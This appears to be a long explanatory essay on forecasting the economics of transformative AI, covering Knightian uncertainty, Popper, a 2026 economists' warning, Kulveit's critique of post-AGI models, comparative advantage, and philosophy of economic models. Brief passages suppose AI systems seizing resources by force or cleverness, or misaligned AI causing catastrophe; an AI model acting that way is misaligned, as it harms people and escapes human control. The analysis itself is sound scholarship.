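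Clements and Hendry's work implies that forecasters should correct a forecast quickly when errors appear. This approach suits Acemoglu's formula, where anyone can replace an old input with a new one, and forecasts for the next year or two. It is much less help to a government that has to decide now how many power stations it will need in 2035.

### Change without probabilities

Forecasters can give possible breaks probabilities too, such as a 5 percent chance each year that average growth will change. Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both thought that such numbers could not be well founded for some kinds of change. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight gave the example of a champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no large set of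 similar cases to count, a situation economists now call Knightian uncertainty. In a 1937 article, Keynes listed the obsolescence of a new invention among the things for which there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability.

Transformative AI seems to have too few precedents for anyone to work out from past frequencies how likely its various economic effects are. The Industrial Revolution is perhaps the only comparable case.

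The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Project Syndicate's *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty* cites the book in criticising the assumption that people can know and quantify the consequences of their decisions in advance. Kay and King discuss Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. Obama's advisers gave very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. Kay and King admire Obama for concluding that nobody knew and that he had to decide anyway.

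Roman Frydman and Morten Nyboe Tabor have built Knightian uncertainty, in which the odds themselves are unknown, into a formal model. Tabor uses AI as an example in *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*. A roulette player can know the exact odds of each number, but AI is moving the economy to a structure that nobody has observed, so nobody can objectively know the odds of AI's effects.

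In Frydman and Tabor's model, the parameters of the economy stay within certain bounds but change in ways that never repeat. For example, suppose AI comes into use on 10 percent of tasks and saves between 30 and 60 percent of the labour cost on each. With a labour share of 60 percent, the gain in TFP is between 1.8 and 3.6 percent. Two people with the same information can rationally expect different gains, such as 2 percent and 3.5 percent. The model gives no reason to think that the midpoint of the range is more likely than either.

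Tabor's claim is weaker than it may sound. He accepts that people can make predictions about AI, including probabilistic ones, but says these are ultimately guesses. He also accepts that the economy has regularities, since economic models would otherwise be useless. His paper *Fixed Models in a Changing World* recommends giving a range of outcomes for each of several possible structures, such as one in which present relations continue and another in which governments regulate AI in a new way. He thinks this is the most anyone can honestly say about the future earnings of AI companies.

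The weak point is the choice of bounds. If technology can change in ways nobody foresees, the saving on each task might turn out to be 80 percent. Bounds wide enough to include every possibility would be too wide to use, and setting narrower ones requires a rough judgement of probability, because it means deciding which outcomes are too unlikely to matter.

Another reply, dating back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is that decisions imply odds even when nobody states them. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a system for finding displaced workers new jobs, which would save $100 billion if mass layoffs came and nothing otherwise. On average, the spending pays off only if the chance of mass layoffs is above 10 percent. A government that weighs average costs and benefits and rejects the system is acting as if the chance is lower.

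This is a good argument against refusing to think about odds, but it doesn't show that the odds are well founded, which is what Knight denied. The odds it yields are also very imprecise, because the decision implies only that the chance is above or below 10 percent. Someone who believes the chance is between 2 and 30 percent can give that range, which is enough to settle some choices. If the system cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying even at 2 percent. If it cost $10 billion, the range would not settle the choice, and the government would need another principle, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

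Because governments still have to decide what to prepare for, Knight's argument supports giving a wide range of odds for the extreme scenario rather than no odds at all.

### Whether anyone can predict discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper went further than Knight and claimed that nobody could predict the course of history, for reasons of logic alone. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument as Popper stated it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It has two premises and a conclusion:

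1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supports the second premise mainly by arguing that people who could say today what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation. Malthus was wrong because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food.

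Popper immediately exempted conditional forecasts from his argument. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that the argument is compatible with testing economic theories by predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". He therefore had no objection in principle to asking how fast the economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. The exemption is safest for short periods, because growth over twenty years would also depend on discoveries that the stated condition leaves out.

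The logical claim is weaker than Popper thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that he defined future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet. This definition implies that nobody has it now, but not that such knowledge will exist, or that people can't predict any of what later generations will accept. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, because people have made so many unexpected discoveries that it would be very surprising if they stopped. Popper's argument then rests on experience as well as logic. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz's *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (2004) defends the argument against some of its critics but concludes that it depends on a weak form of the historicism that Popper was attacking.

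Popper's reasoning covers the content of discoveries but not their pace, and this limit matters more for forecasts of AI. Anyone who could describe a future theorem in full would already have it, but people can predict how fast a field will advance without knowing what it will find. Mises Wire mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. For decades, engineers correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, before they had invented the methods that would make this possible. The idea production function in growth models is a forecast of the same kind, because it gives the rate of new ideas without specifying what they are.

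The pace of progress is much easier to predict when progress consists of many small discoveries. If a field makes 100 independent discoveries in an average year, the number will be between 90 and 110 in about seven years out of ten. If progress depends on large discoveries that come once a decade on average, 37 percent of decades will have none and 26 percent will have two or more. In the second case, forecasters can say little about the pace unless they know something about what the discoveries will be.

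Progress in AI probably comes from both steady improvements and unpredictable new ideas. Many separate improvements in chips and software have steeply reduced the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and extending that trend by a year or two seems reasonable. But whether a robot will soon be able to repair power lines may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. This uncertainty is a serious problem for growth models in which the last tasks left to humans are bottlenecks.

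But Popper's argument supports low forecasts no more than high ones. Malthus went wrong by assuming that farming would improve slowly, which was a forecast of how much people would learn. An economist who projects 2 percent growth because discoveries are unpredictable makes the same sort of assumption.

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what might cause a revolution and change their practices to prevent it. A convincing forecast of mass unemployment might lead a government to adopt policies that prevent it. The forecast would then be wrong, but the model behind it might have been right about what would have happened without those policies.

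The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished between predicting patterns and predicting quantities. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared an economy to a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knows the rules and the players can say what sort of game it will be, but can't work out the score without knowing the state of every player's attention and muscles at every moment. Hayek thought predictions of patterns were still scientific, because facts could refute them.

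The gain in GDP is about 20 times as large in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario as in their modest one, so the model is little help in forecasting its size. But in all three of their scenarios, workers in cognitive occupations do worse than other workers, and the labour share falls. A government could plan for that pattern without trusting any of the numbers.

Even a pattern depends on assumptions. Workers outside cognitive occupations do better in these scenarios because the model assumes that AI affects only cognitive tasks. If robots improved quickly, the pattern could reverse. Hayek's distinction helps identify which results hold across a range of inputs, but those results can still be wrong if all the scenarios share a false assumption.

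### A warning without a number

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, issued a public warning that gave neither a quantity nor a probability. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised. Two days later, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

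The three-paragraph statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to steer the technology so that it "complements humans and benefits society".

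No event could refute the claims, because they use only "may" and "could". People could sign whether they put the chance of such a transformation at 2 percent or 60 percent. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the vague wording. The signatories included Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little to growth, and Korinek, whose models allow it to add a great deal.

Many journalists read the statement as an admission of ignorance. In *We are driving in the fog*, published in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that economists were admitting they were "flying blind". The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* called the statement a confession rather than a set of predictions. Lichtenberg attributed the remark about fog to Korinek, but it came from Cunningham. In the same announcement, Korinek sounded surer that change would come soon, saying that AI might give societies only a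 few years to adapt.

Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* interprets the statement differently, as a sign that economists increasingly agree that the risk of large-scale disruption is growing. Both interpretations can be right, because economists can think a risk has grown without knowing how large it is. Platformer also reports that economists disagreed about the likely outcome in a Wall Street Journal survey a month earlier. Of the 16 leading economists surveyed, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

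Some signatories gave numbers separately. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That forecast is much more useful to a government than the statement he signed, because later data can show whether it was right.

The main objection from economists who refused to sign was that nobody knows enough to steer AI. Noah Smith, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, argues that inventors can't tell whether a technology will replace workers or make them more useful. In 1765, James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but a boom in hiring them followed. Axios quotes a similar objection from John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, who was glad that nobody had tried to steer the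 development of the steam engine.

Smith is right that the uses of a new technology are hard to predict, which is a strong objection to detailed plans for directing research. But he also argues that action may be unnecessary because employment among young people has barely changed since ChatGPT came out. This inference would fail after a structural break, because employment figures up to mid-2026 reflect the AI that firms were using then, while the statement is about AI that may be far more powerful.

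In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee agrees that AI will transform the economy but doubts it will do so in an unprecedented way by 2030. He supports acting now to understand AI's effects, and rejects only the call to build new incentives and institutions before anyone knows what those effects will be. In his own version of the statement, he asks governments and companies to build the capacity to respond quickly.

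His distinction between studying AI and steering it makes sense even without precise odds. Research is cheap compared with the possible losses, so it is worth funding even if the chance of a transformation is only a few percent. Steering could do a lot of harm if governments mistakenly discouraged useful technology. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the policy and the odds, neither of which the statement specifies.

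## The objection that the models' basic assumptions will not survive advanced AI

Lucas and Popper gave reasons why a changing economy is hard to forecast, but neither doubted that it would still consist of people who work, own things and buy things. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, does doubt this in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). Kulveit argues that when economists write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, they change the numbers in their models but keep the structure. That mostly worked for earlier technologies, but Kulveit thinks that for AGI it makes most of the modelling "irrelevant or actively misleading", and that simply admitting the subject is hard would leave readers less confused.

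In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham (2026) writes that he had studied the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks this might happen, and that things would "go bananas" if it did.

### What the models keep from a human economy

Kulveit describes economists as reducing an enormously complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The hard part is choosing what to keep. The mathematics is usually right, so checking it does little to establish whether the conclusion will hold. For example, the growth rate of the AK economy, in which machines do all the work, takes one line to derive. Whether any real economy will behave that way depends on what the derivation leaves out, such as who owns the machines.

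Kulveit's first example is consumption. In standard models only people consume, because even the profits of firms end up with human owners. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would be consumption too. Korinek (2018) had already allowed for this in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, which treats people and machines alike as entities that supply work and use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. In this model, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, while more productive ones can support a larger human population. An economy with no people is also possible. The division of resources between people and machines depends on what the machines own and save, or on what they can take by force or by being cleverer.

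Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with parents, who can change what the child wants just by explaining consequences or suggesting something new. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes the effect this would have on measures of welfare. Economists normally treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer is better off, but an AI system that first creates a want and then satisfies it may raise sales without helping anyone. GDP forecasts could still hold, since GDP counts the sales either way, but it would be harder to defend the claim that higher GDP means better lives.

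Most models assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out that ownership is often only an entry in a database, which has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. The assumption that owners keep their property affects predictions of growth as well as distribution. If fear of confiscation cut saving in the AK economy from 30 to 15 percent of output, growth would fall from 10 to 2.5 percent a year.

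Models of competition assume separate, countable firms and people. It isn't obvious whether a million copies of one AI system are a million competitors or one. It is also unclear what would happen to firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market for everything is costly, so it is sometimes cheaper to employ an accountant than to find one for each job. AI could lower the cost of both using markets and managing firms, which might make firms larger or smaller. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the effects of AI agents on markets and organisations among the open questions for economists. One reader of Kulveit's essay added that most models assume near-perfect competition, while AI may concentrate market power, especially among hardware makers.

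The last example is the distinction between capital and labour. AI might blur it, since AI could be produced quickly, unlike farmers, and learn new jobs, unlike tractors. Economists have dealt with this problem better than with the others, because the AK model and task-based models already allow machines to take over people's work.

### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Some economists argue that comparative advantage will let people keep valuable work even if AI is better at everything. Under this principle, someone who is worse at every task still gains by specialising in the tasks where they are least far behind.

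Suppose that in an hour a person can write one page of analysis or translate four pages, and an AI system can do 100 pages of either. For each page translated, the AI system gives up a page of analysis, while the person gives up only a quarter of a page. If there are few AI systems, all busy with analysis that sells for $10 a page, then anyone who wants a translation has to pay $10 a page to hire an AI system away from analysis. The person can charge the same price and earn $40 an hour.

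Now suppose that anyone can start another copy of the AI system for $1 an hour. The new copy translates 100 pages in that hour without taking any time away from analysis. Competition drives the price of a page of either translation or analysis down to one cent, and the person earns four cents an hour. The theorem is still true, since the person still gives up less analysis per page of translation than the AI system does. But it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on, and Kulveit notes that it is consistent even with wages 10,000 times below the legal minimum.

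At such wages, small frictions are enough to end employment. If a manager who earns $30 an hour spends one minute explaining a task, that minute costs 50 cents, more than the worker earns in 12 hours. Kulveit compares such workers to small children today, whom firms would not employ for ordinary work at any wage.

Restrepo's model of AGI gives the same rule for wages, which converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. In the example, that is 4% of the cost of running the AI system for an hour. The result therefore depends on the price of computing as well as on copying, because each copy of a program needs chips and electricity even though making the copy costs almost nothing. If a shortage of chips raised the cost of running the AI system to $1,000 an hour, the wage would be back at $40. Kulveit's case is therefore about what happens once the supply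 of chips and power has caught up with demand, which could take many years.

The four-cent wage also doesn't show by itself how much poorer the worker is, because that depends on how fast wages fall compared with the prices of the things workers buy. Korinek makes this point in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. An hour's work still buys four pages of translation, as it did when the wage was $40. The worker is poorer only because food and housing have not also become a thousand times cheaper. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce.

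The example also assumes that buyers don't care who translated the page. The number of people who could live on work that customers want a person to do depends on customers' tastes, so it can't be derived from the principle of comparative advantage.

### Ten assumptions at 60 percent each

Kulveit uses a short calculation to show that an analysis is worth little if it ignores many considerations that could each reverse its result. Suppose there are ten of these, and the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

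Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. Stable property rights, human ownership of capital and human control of government would probably survive or fail together. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that people stay in control of advanced AI. If they do, each assumption independently has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 7.5 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 36 percent, or 60 times Kulveit's figure.

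Dependence can also lower the chance that all ten assumptions hold, and that chance is zero if any two of them can't both be true. Kulveit thinks some models combine assumptions that are unlikely to be true together, and gives the comparative advantage argument as an example. The argument assumes that firms can buy and reproduce AI like any machine, but comparative advantage protects wages only if AI systems are too scarce to do all the work.

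The calculation also assumes that any single failure would overturn the result. If only one failure in five did so, and the ten assumptions were independent, the result would have a 43 percent chance (0.92^10) of surviving. The 0.6 percent figure is best read as a warning about long chains of assumptions, not as an estimate for any actual model, because nobody has shown that a published model has ten independent assumptions of this kind.

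### Looking for a result that flips

One commenter was disappointed that the essay did not name a published model whose conclusion fails once AI systems can consume goods or change people's preferences. The commenter thought forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share would hold in both cases.

This is mostly right for growth. Suppose that AI systems own half the capital in the AK economy and save 60 percent of their income, while people save 30 percent of theirs. The economy then grows by 17.5 percent in the first year, so the forecast of 10 percent was too low, but it correctly predicted that the economy would grow.

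The objection is stronger against forecasts of who gets the income. In the same example, capital owned by AI systems grows by 25 percent a year and capital owned by people by 10 percent. After 20 years people have nearly seven times as much capital as they started with, but their share of the total has fallen from half to 7 percent.

This objection bears directly on *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), one of the two works that Kulveit names as targets. Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit was wrong about the past. As capital accumulated, it became less useful without more workers, so returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once machines can replace workers completely, this correction stops and nearly all wealth ends up with those who were richest at the start and who save the most, unless governments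 around the world tax capital heavily.

*Dos Capital*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but lists four premises that Trammell and Patel left unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that property rights last indefinitely. If AI systems can own capital, the argument that the most patient savers end up owning most of the wealth applies to them as well.

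Trammell and Patel's aim was limited to exploring what follows if Piketty's account holds in an economy driven by capital. They also discuss whether democracy would last. They suggest that political power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being needed for production, so people might keep a say in government after their work had lost its value. Another commenter thought they needed to add only a short disclaimer saying that they assume well-behaved AI and lasting legal and market institutions.

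Kulveit answered with a case that the disclaimer might not cover. A philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than people, and lets it keep and reinvest whatever its discoveries earn. The AI systems do what the founder asked, and the law protects the foundation's property, but none of its income goes to people. If enough foundations like this outgrew everyone else, people could end up owning almost nothing even though no AI system had disobeyed.

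This is a good answer to the request for a result that reverses, because Trammell and Patel themselves expect a growing share of income to go to foundations that commit to spending slowly. Extending their argument one step changes its main question from which people will own the world's capital to whether people will own it at all. The case for taxing capital would still hold, but the tax would have to apply to owners that are not people.

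Kulveit also criticizes Acemoglu's forecast, giving its central assumptions around a one in a thousand chance of holding. The objection is weaker here because Acemoglu was forecasting ten years of AI that affects a fifth of tasks, not a world with AGI. Anyone who expects AGI within those ten years should reject the forecast, but their disagreement is with an input that Acemoglu stated openly.

Kulveit names Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes. But a critic in a related online discussion objected that Korinek and Suh simulate a collapse in wages without considering whether society would stay stable enough for the rest of their model to apply.

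### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, agreed with the essay. He said that papers on transformative AI are very hard to publish because reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, while papers that make small changes to established models are accepted easily. He and two colleagues had already worked on a replacement for one of the assumptions that Kulveit criticizes.

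Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything takes a physical action and instructions for it. In a warehouse, either a person or a forklift can lift a crate, and either a person or a program can decide where it goes. But no amount of lifting makes up for not knowing where to put it. They therefore group the inputs by what they do:

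output = F(human physical work + machines, human thinking + computer programs)

Economists can divide the inputs to production into hardware, which includes computer chips, and software. People and machines can replace each other within each group, but hardware and software are poor substitutes for each other. The usual model of capital and labour is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. This describes an industrial economy fairly well, which is why the division between capital and labour worked for so long.

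The framework can also account for past growth. US output grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, and Growiec and colleagues attribute 1.1 percentage points of that to human thinking, 0.75 to programs, 0.6 to machines and 0.2 to physical work. This division is rough. When they used German data to allow for changes in what people do within each job, the contribution of programs rose to 1.3 points and that of machines fell to 0.3.

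The future depends almost entirely on whether programs can do every essential kind of thinking. If they can't, human thought remains the bottleneck, and growth stays close to its present rate or slows down. If they can, output eventually grows as fast as computing power, which on past trends would be 20 to 30 percent a year. Wages would stop growing if AI could replace people perfectly, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

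These results are familiar because an economy whose output is proportional to its machines is an AK economy. The 20 to 30 percent comes from decades in which chips got steadily cheaper and made up a small part of the economy, and Growiec and colleagues mention that physical limits have already slowed the shrinking of chips. Even with the new categories, the results still depend on elasticities. With their elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and software, unlimited software combined with today's hardware would make output about 60 times as large, but with 0.6, which they cite as the usual estimate for capital and labour, it would be only 3.4 times as large. They had no earlier estimates, so they chose values that roughly reproduced past growth, the labour share and the pay gap between physical and cognitive work.

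The framework corrects only one of the five assumptions. It doesn't specify who owns the machines or whether AI systems consume. It also assumes that energy and raw materials will never run short, which is a little odd for a theory built on physics, and its creators leave relaxing that assumption to later research. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a post about the paper, Growiec warns that the predictions for jobs and the labour share hold only if AI that pursues the wrong goals doesn't cause a catastrophe first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same production function to study growth and the risk of human extinction together.

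### Assumptions that suit the conclusion

Kulveit also suspects that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then choose assumptions that lead to it mathematically, a complaint economists made about each other long before AI. So many models are possible that an economist with different intuitions could have found one that supported a different conclusion.

Edward Leamer made a well-known version of this objection in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983). He estimated how many murders each execution prevents, using the same data on US states each time but varying which other influences on murder a researcher might consider important. The estimates ranged from more than 20 murders prevented per execution to more than ten caused. Leamer concluded that the estimates were too fragile to believe, and wanted economists to report how much their results change when their assumptions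 do. Aghion and Bunel did this when they ran Acemoglu's formula with low and high inputs, but their range doesn't account for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), which Kulveit cites, explains how assumptions can stand in for evidence. If wages rise by 10 percent and firms cut working hours by 5 percent, an economist who assumes that nothing else changed will conclude that a 1 percent rise in wages reduces hours by 0.5 percent. Another, who assumes that firms would have increased hours by 5 percent at the old wage, will put the reduction at about 1 percent. The data can't show which assumption is right. In a large model with many such assumptions, readers may not notice which of them produced the result. Romer thought that economists' reluctance to challenge leading colleagues had made the problem worse.

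Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, was more concerned with how people use models afterwards. In *Chameleons* (2014), he describes models with doubtful assumptions whose conclusions people apply to the real world. When someone questions a model's assumptions, its defenders reply that it is only a model and nobody should take it so literally, but they later go back to drawing practical conclusions from it. Kulveit finds the same pattern in work on AGI, where summaries and posts about papers omit the limits stated in them. The $44 trillion headlines are a clear example, although in that case the claim changed mostly as people repeated it.

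Pfleiderer recommends checking a model's assumptions against what we already know about the world before using its results. That works well for banks, which economists can observe, but much less well for an economy with AGI. Kulveit objects to narrow analyses presented as broad ones. He would accept either a broad analysis that accounts for every important consideration, including politics and military power, or a narrow one with clearly stated limits.

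Defenders of formal models reply that critics can challenge an assumption more easily when it is written down. The dispute over Trammell and Patel supports them. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht examines their argument by focusing on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Most estimates put it well below one, too low for wealth to concentrate in the way Piketty described. Trammell and Patel agree that it has been low in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates, but argue that AI will raise it. Both sides therefore know what evidence would bear on the dispute, such as firms replacing workers with machines much more readily than before.

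Kulveit's essay contains no model, and its readers had to ask which published results he thought were false. The 0.6 percent figure is the easiest to test because the numbers behind it are written down. But this defence of models covers only written assumptions, and a table of parameters would not have shown that Trammell and Patel expected people to keep owning the capital. Kulveit asks modellers to say whether the AI systems in their models are agents, whether they own capital or consume, and what kind of government the model requires. Modellers could answer in a paragraph, which would give critics specific assumptions to dispute.

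## What philosophers of economics say a model can do

Doubtful assumptions would matter less if a model were known to predict well, but nobody can yet check this for models of transformative AI. Their value therefore depends largely on whether a model must predict to be useful. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since 1836, when John Stuart Mill published an essay on the method of economics. *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman 2007) reprints Mill's essay and several later answers.

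Only one work in this debate is about AI, a 2024 blog essay called *Sci-fi economics*, which defends modelling economies that do not exist yet. The others are about economic models in general. The philosophers mostly discuss small models of a single market or a city. Vergara Fernández (2018), in *The Use of Models in Economics*, points out that philosophers have seldom studied models of whole economies, even since the financial crisis of 2008. What they would accept as evidence about AI and growth therefore has to be inferred from their general views.

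A good test case is the claim that hard-to-automate tasks will cap growth, as in the earlier example where output only doubled after half of all tasks became free. Supporters and critics of this bottleneck model agree on its algebra but disagree about whether it supports any prediction about a real economy.

### Judging a model by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the way to test a theory is to see whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. His example was the formula for falling bodies, which is exact only in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and that number alone doesn't show whether the pressure is close enough to zero for the formula to work. It works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Friedman concluded that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are right, and that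 important theories always have unrealistic assumptions because they explain a lot with a little.

By this standard, the bottleneck model is not at fault for giving every pair of tasks the same elasticity. It needs to make predictions that facts could contradict, and it does. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on that task should halve relative to spending on other tasks, but with an elasticity of two it should quadruple. Friedman would also accept a prediction about the past, as long as the economist did not already know the answer, so the model could be tested against old company accounts that show what firms spent on clerical work as computers took it over.

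These tests concern a few tasks at a time, whereas the cap on growth concerns an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Success in the first case may not carry over to the second. In Friedman's own example, the formula that works for a ball dropped from a roof fails for one dropped from 30,000 feet. He also had little advice for people who must decide before the event. He conceded that they may have to judge a theory on inadequate evidence, and that success with one kind of event should raise confidence about another kind only as far as the two are alike. People disagree about how much an economy with advanced AI would be like earlier ones.

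The philosopher Daniel Hausman compares Friedman's position to buying a used car without looking under the hood. The buyer cares only about how the car will drive, and would need no other evidence if a test drive could cover the car's whole future. A real test drive covers only a few miles, so a mechanic's opinion is useful too, especially if the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions. This reply is convincing, and it is especially relevant to AI because the conditions would be so new. Direct evidence about the assumptions, such as how easily hospitals can replace one kind of work with another, therefore also counts for or against the bottleneck claim.

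Hausman grants that some faults in a model do not matter, just as a broken air conditioner does not matter in Alaska. Treating all tasks as equal in size is probably harmless, but giving every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution may matter.

### Tendencies and isolated causes

Mill thought economists could discover little by comparing outcomes. To find out whether trade restrictions make a country richer, they would need two countries alike in everything except trade policy, and no such pair exists. He wanted them to start from causes they already understood, such as the desire for wealth, and deduce what those causes would do on their own. To apply the result to a real case, they would then add or subtract the effects of the other causes at work, which he called "disturbing causes". Mill compared a theorist who skips this last step to a geographer who knows the latitude and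 longitude of every port but can't tell a sailor where the ship is.

In Hausman's modern version of this view, the basic claims of economics are inexact, meaning that they hold when nothing interferes. Economists test predictions deduced from these claims. When a prediction fails, they compare possible reasons, including a disturbing cause and a false basic claim. Mill also wanted economists to check their conclusions against events, because a mismatch is often the only sign that they have overlooked something.

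On this view, the bottleneck claim describes a tendency of scarce tasks to hold output below what it would otherwise be. Evidence that tasks depend on one another would support it. A year of 15 percent growth would not refute it, because growth might have been 30 percent without the bottleneck. This makes the claim easier to defend but much less useful to a finance ministry, which wants to know how fast the economy will grow. To work that out, the ministry would also need to know how quickly robots will improve and how far firms can redesign work to avoid the scarce tasks, both of which are at least as uncertain as the bottleneck.

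Mill's method also assumes that the effects of separate causes add up, as forces do in mechanics. The economist Robert Sugden objects that Mill gave no adequate reason to believe this about societies, and the bottleneck model shows how it can fail. With an elasticity of 0.5, making either half of all tasks free doubles output. Making both halves free would remove any limit on output, because no scarce task would remain. Adding the two separate effects would predict only a tripling of output, and multiplying them only a quadrupling.

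The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends unrealistic assumptions that exclude every cause but one, so that a model can isolate that cause's effect. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (Cartwright 2007), she compares economic models to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo made his plane as smooth as he could because friction would have obscured the effect he wanted to study.

Cartwright's defence covers fewer economic models than one might hope. Economics has few basic principles, so economists have to add many assumptions about how their imaginary economy fits together before they can derive anything interesting, and the result may depend on those assumptions. In *If No Capacities then No Credible Worlds* (2009), she concludes that applying such a result to a real situation "seems a bad bet".

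The bottleneck model has this problem, because its cap on output depends partly on how the modeller arranges the tasks. Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size. Within each industry, tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, but buyers switch easily between the two products, with an elasticity of two. AI then makes half of all tasks free, and the people who did them stay idle. If the free tasks are half of those in each industry, output doubles, as in the simple model. If they are all of the tasks in one industry, output has no limit, because buyers can replace the scarce product with more of the abundant one. AI has taken over the same share of tasks in both cases.

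Economists can look for this kind of dependence by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the result still holds. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, describe the refinement of economic models as a systematic search for such dependence, and argue that it produces knowledge. The cap holds when the number of tasks or their relative size changes, but it can fail when some elasticities are above one, as the two industries show. This shows economists which assumption needs evidence, but the evidence has to come from outside the model. They can also miss an error that every version of the model shares, such as a fixed list of tasks.

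### Reasoning from imaginary economies

Sugden noticed that some of the most admired models in economics make no clear prediction and do not isolate anything very neatly. One is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In it, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, quality is spread evenly from worthless upwards, and every car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only cars worth $1,000 or less to them. The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same reasoning applies at any lower price, so no cars are sold.

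His other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and each coin moves if too few of its neighbours are its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces sharply divided neighbourhoods.

In Sugden's view, models like Akerlof's used-car market, where no cars sell, and Schelling's checkerboard city describe places that could exist, like the setting of a realistic novel. They are not simplified descriptions of real places. Someone who knows that Baltimore and Philadelphia are segregated might expect Cleveland to be segregated too, and people can reason in the same way from Schelling's city to a real one if the imaginary city is credible. To make it credible, its assumptions must be consistent with each other and with what is known about how people behave.

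In *If no capacities then no credible worlds*, Cartwright answered that such parallel worlds usually still serve to isolate causes, so the difficulty with added assumptions remains. Sugden compared the two accounts in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* and argued that his own captures important parts of what scientists do.

On Sugden's account, a supporter of the bottleneck claim could point to real economies that resemble the imaginary one. The American economy is a good candidate because of what happened to farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much more of it, so growth came to depend on the rest of the economy.

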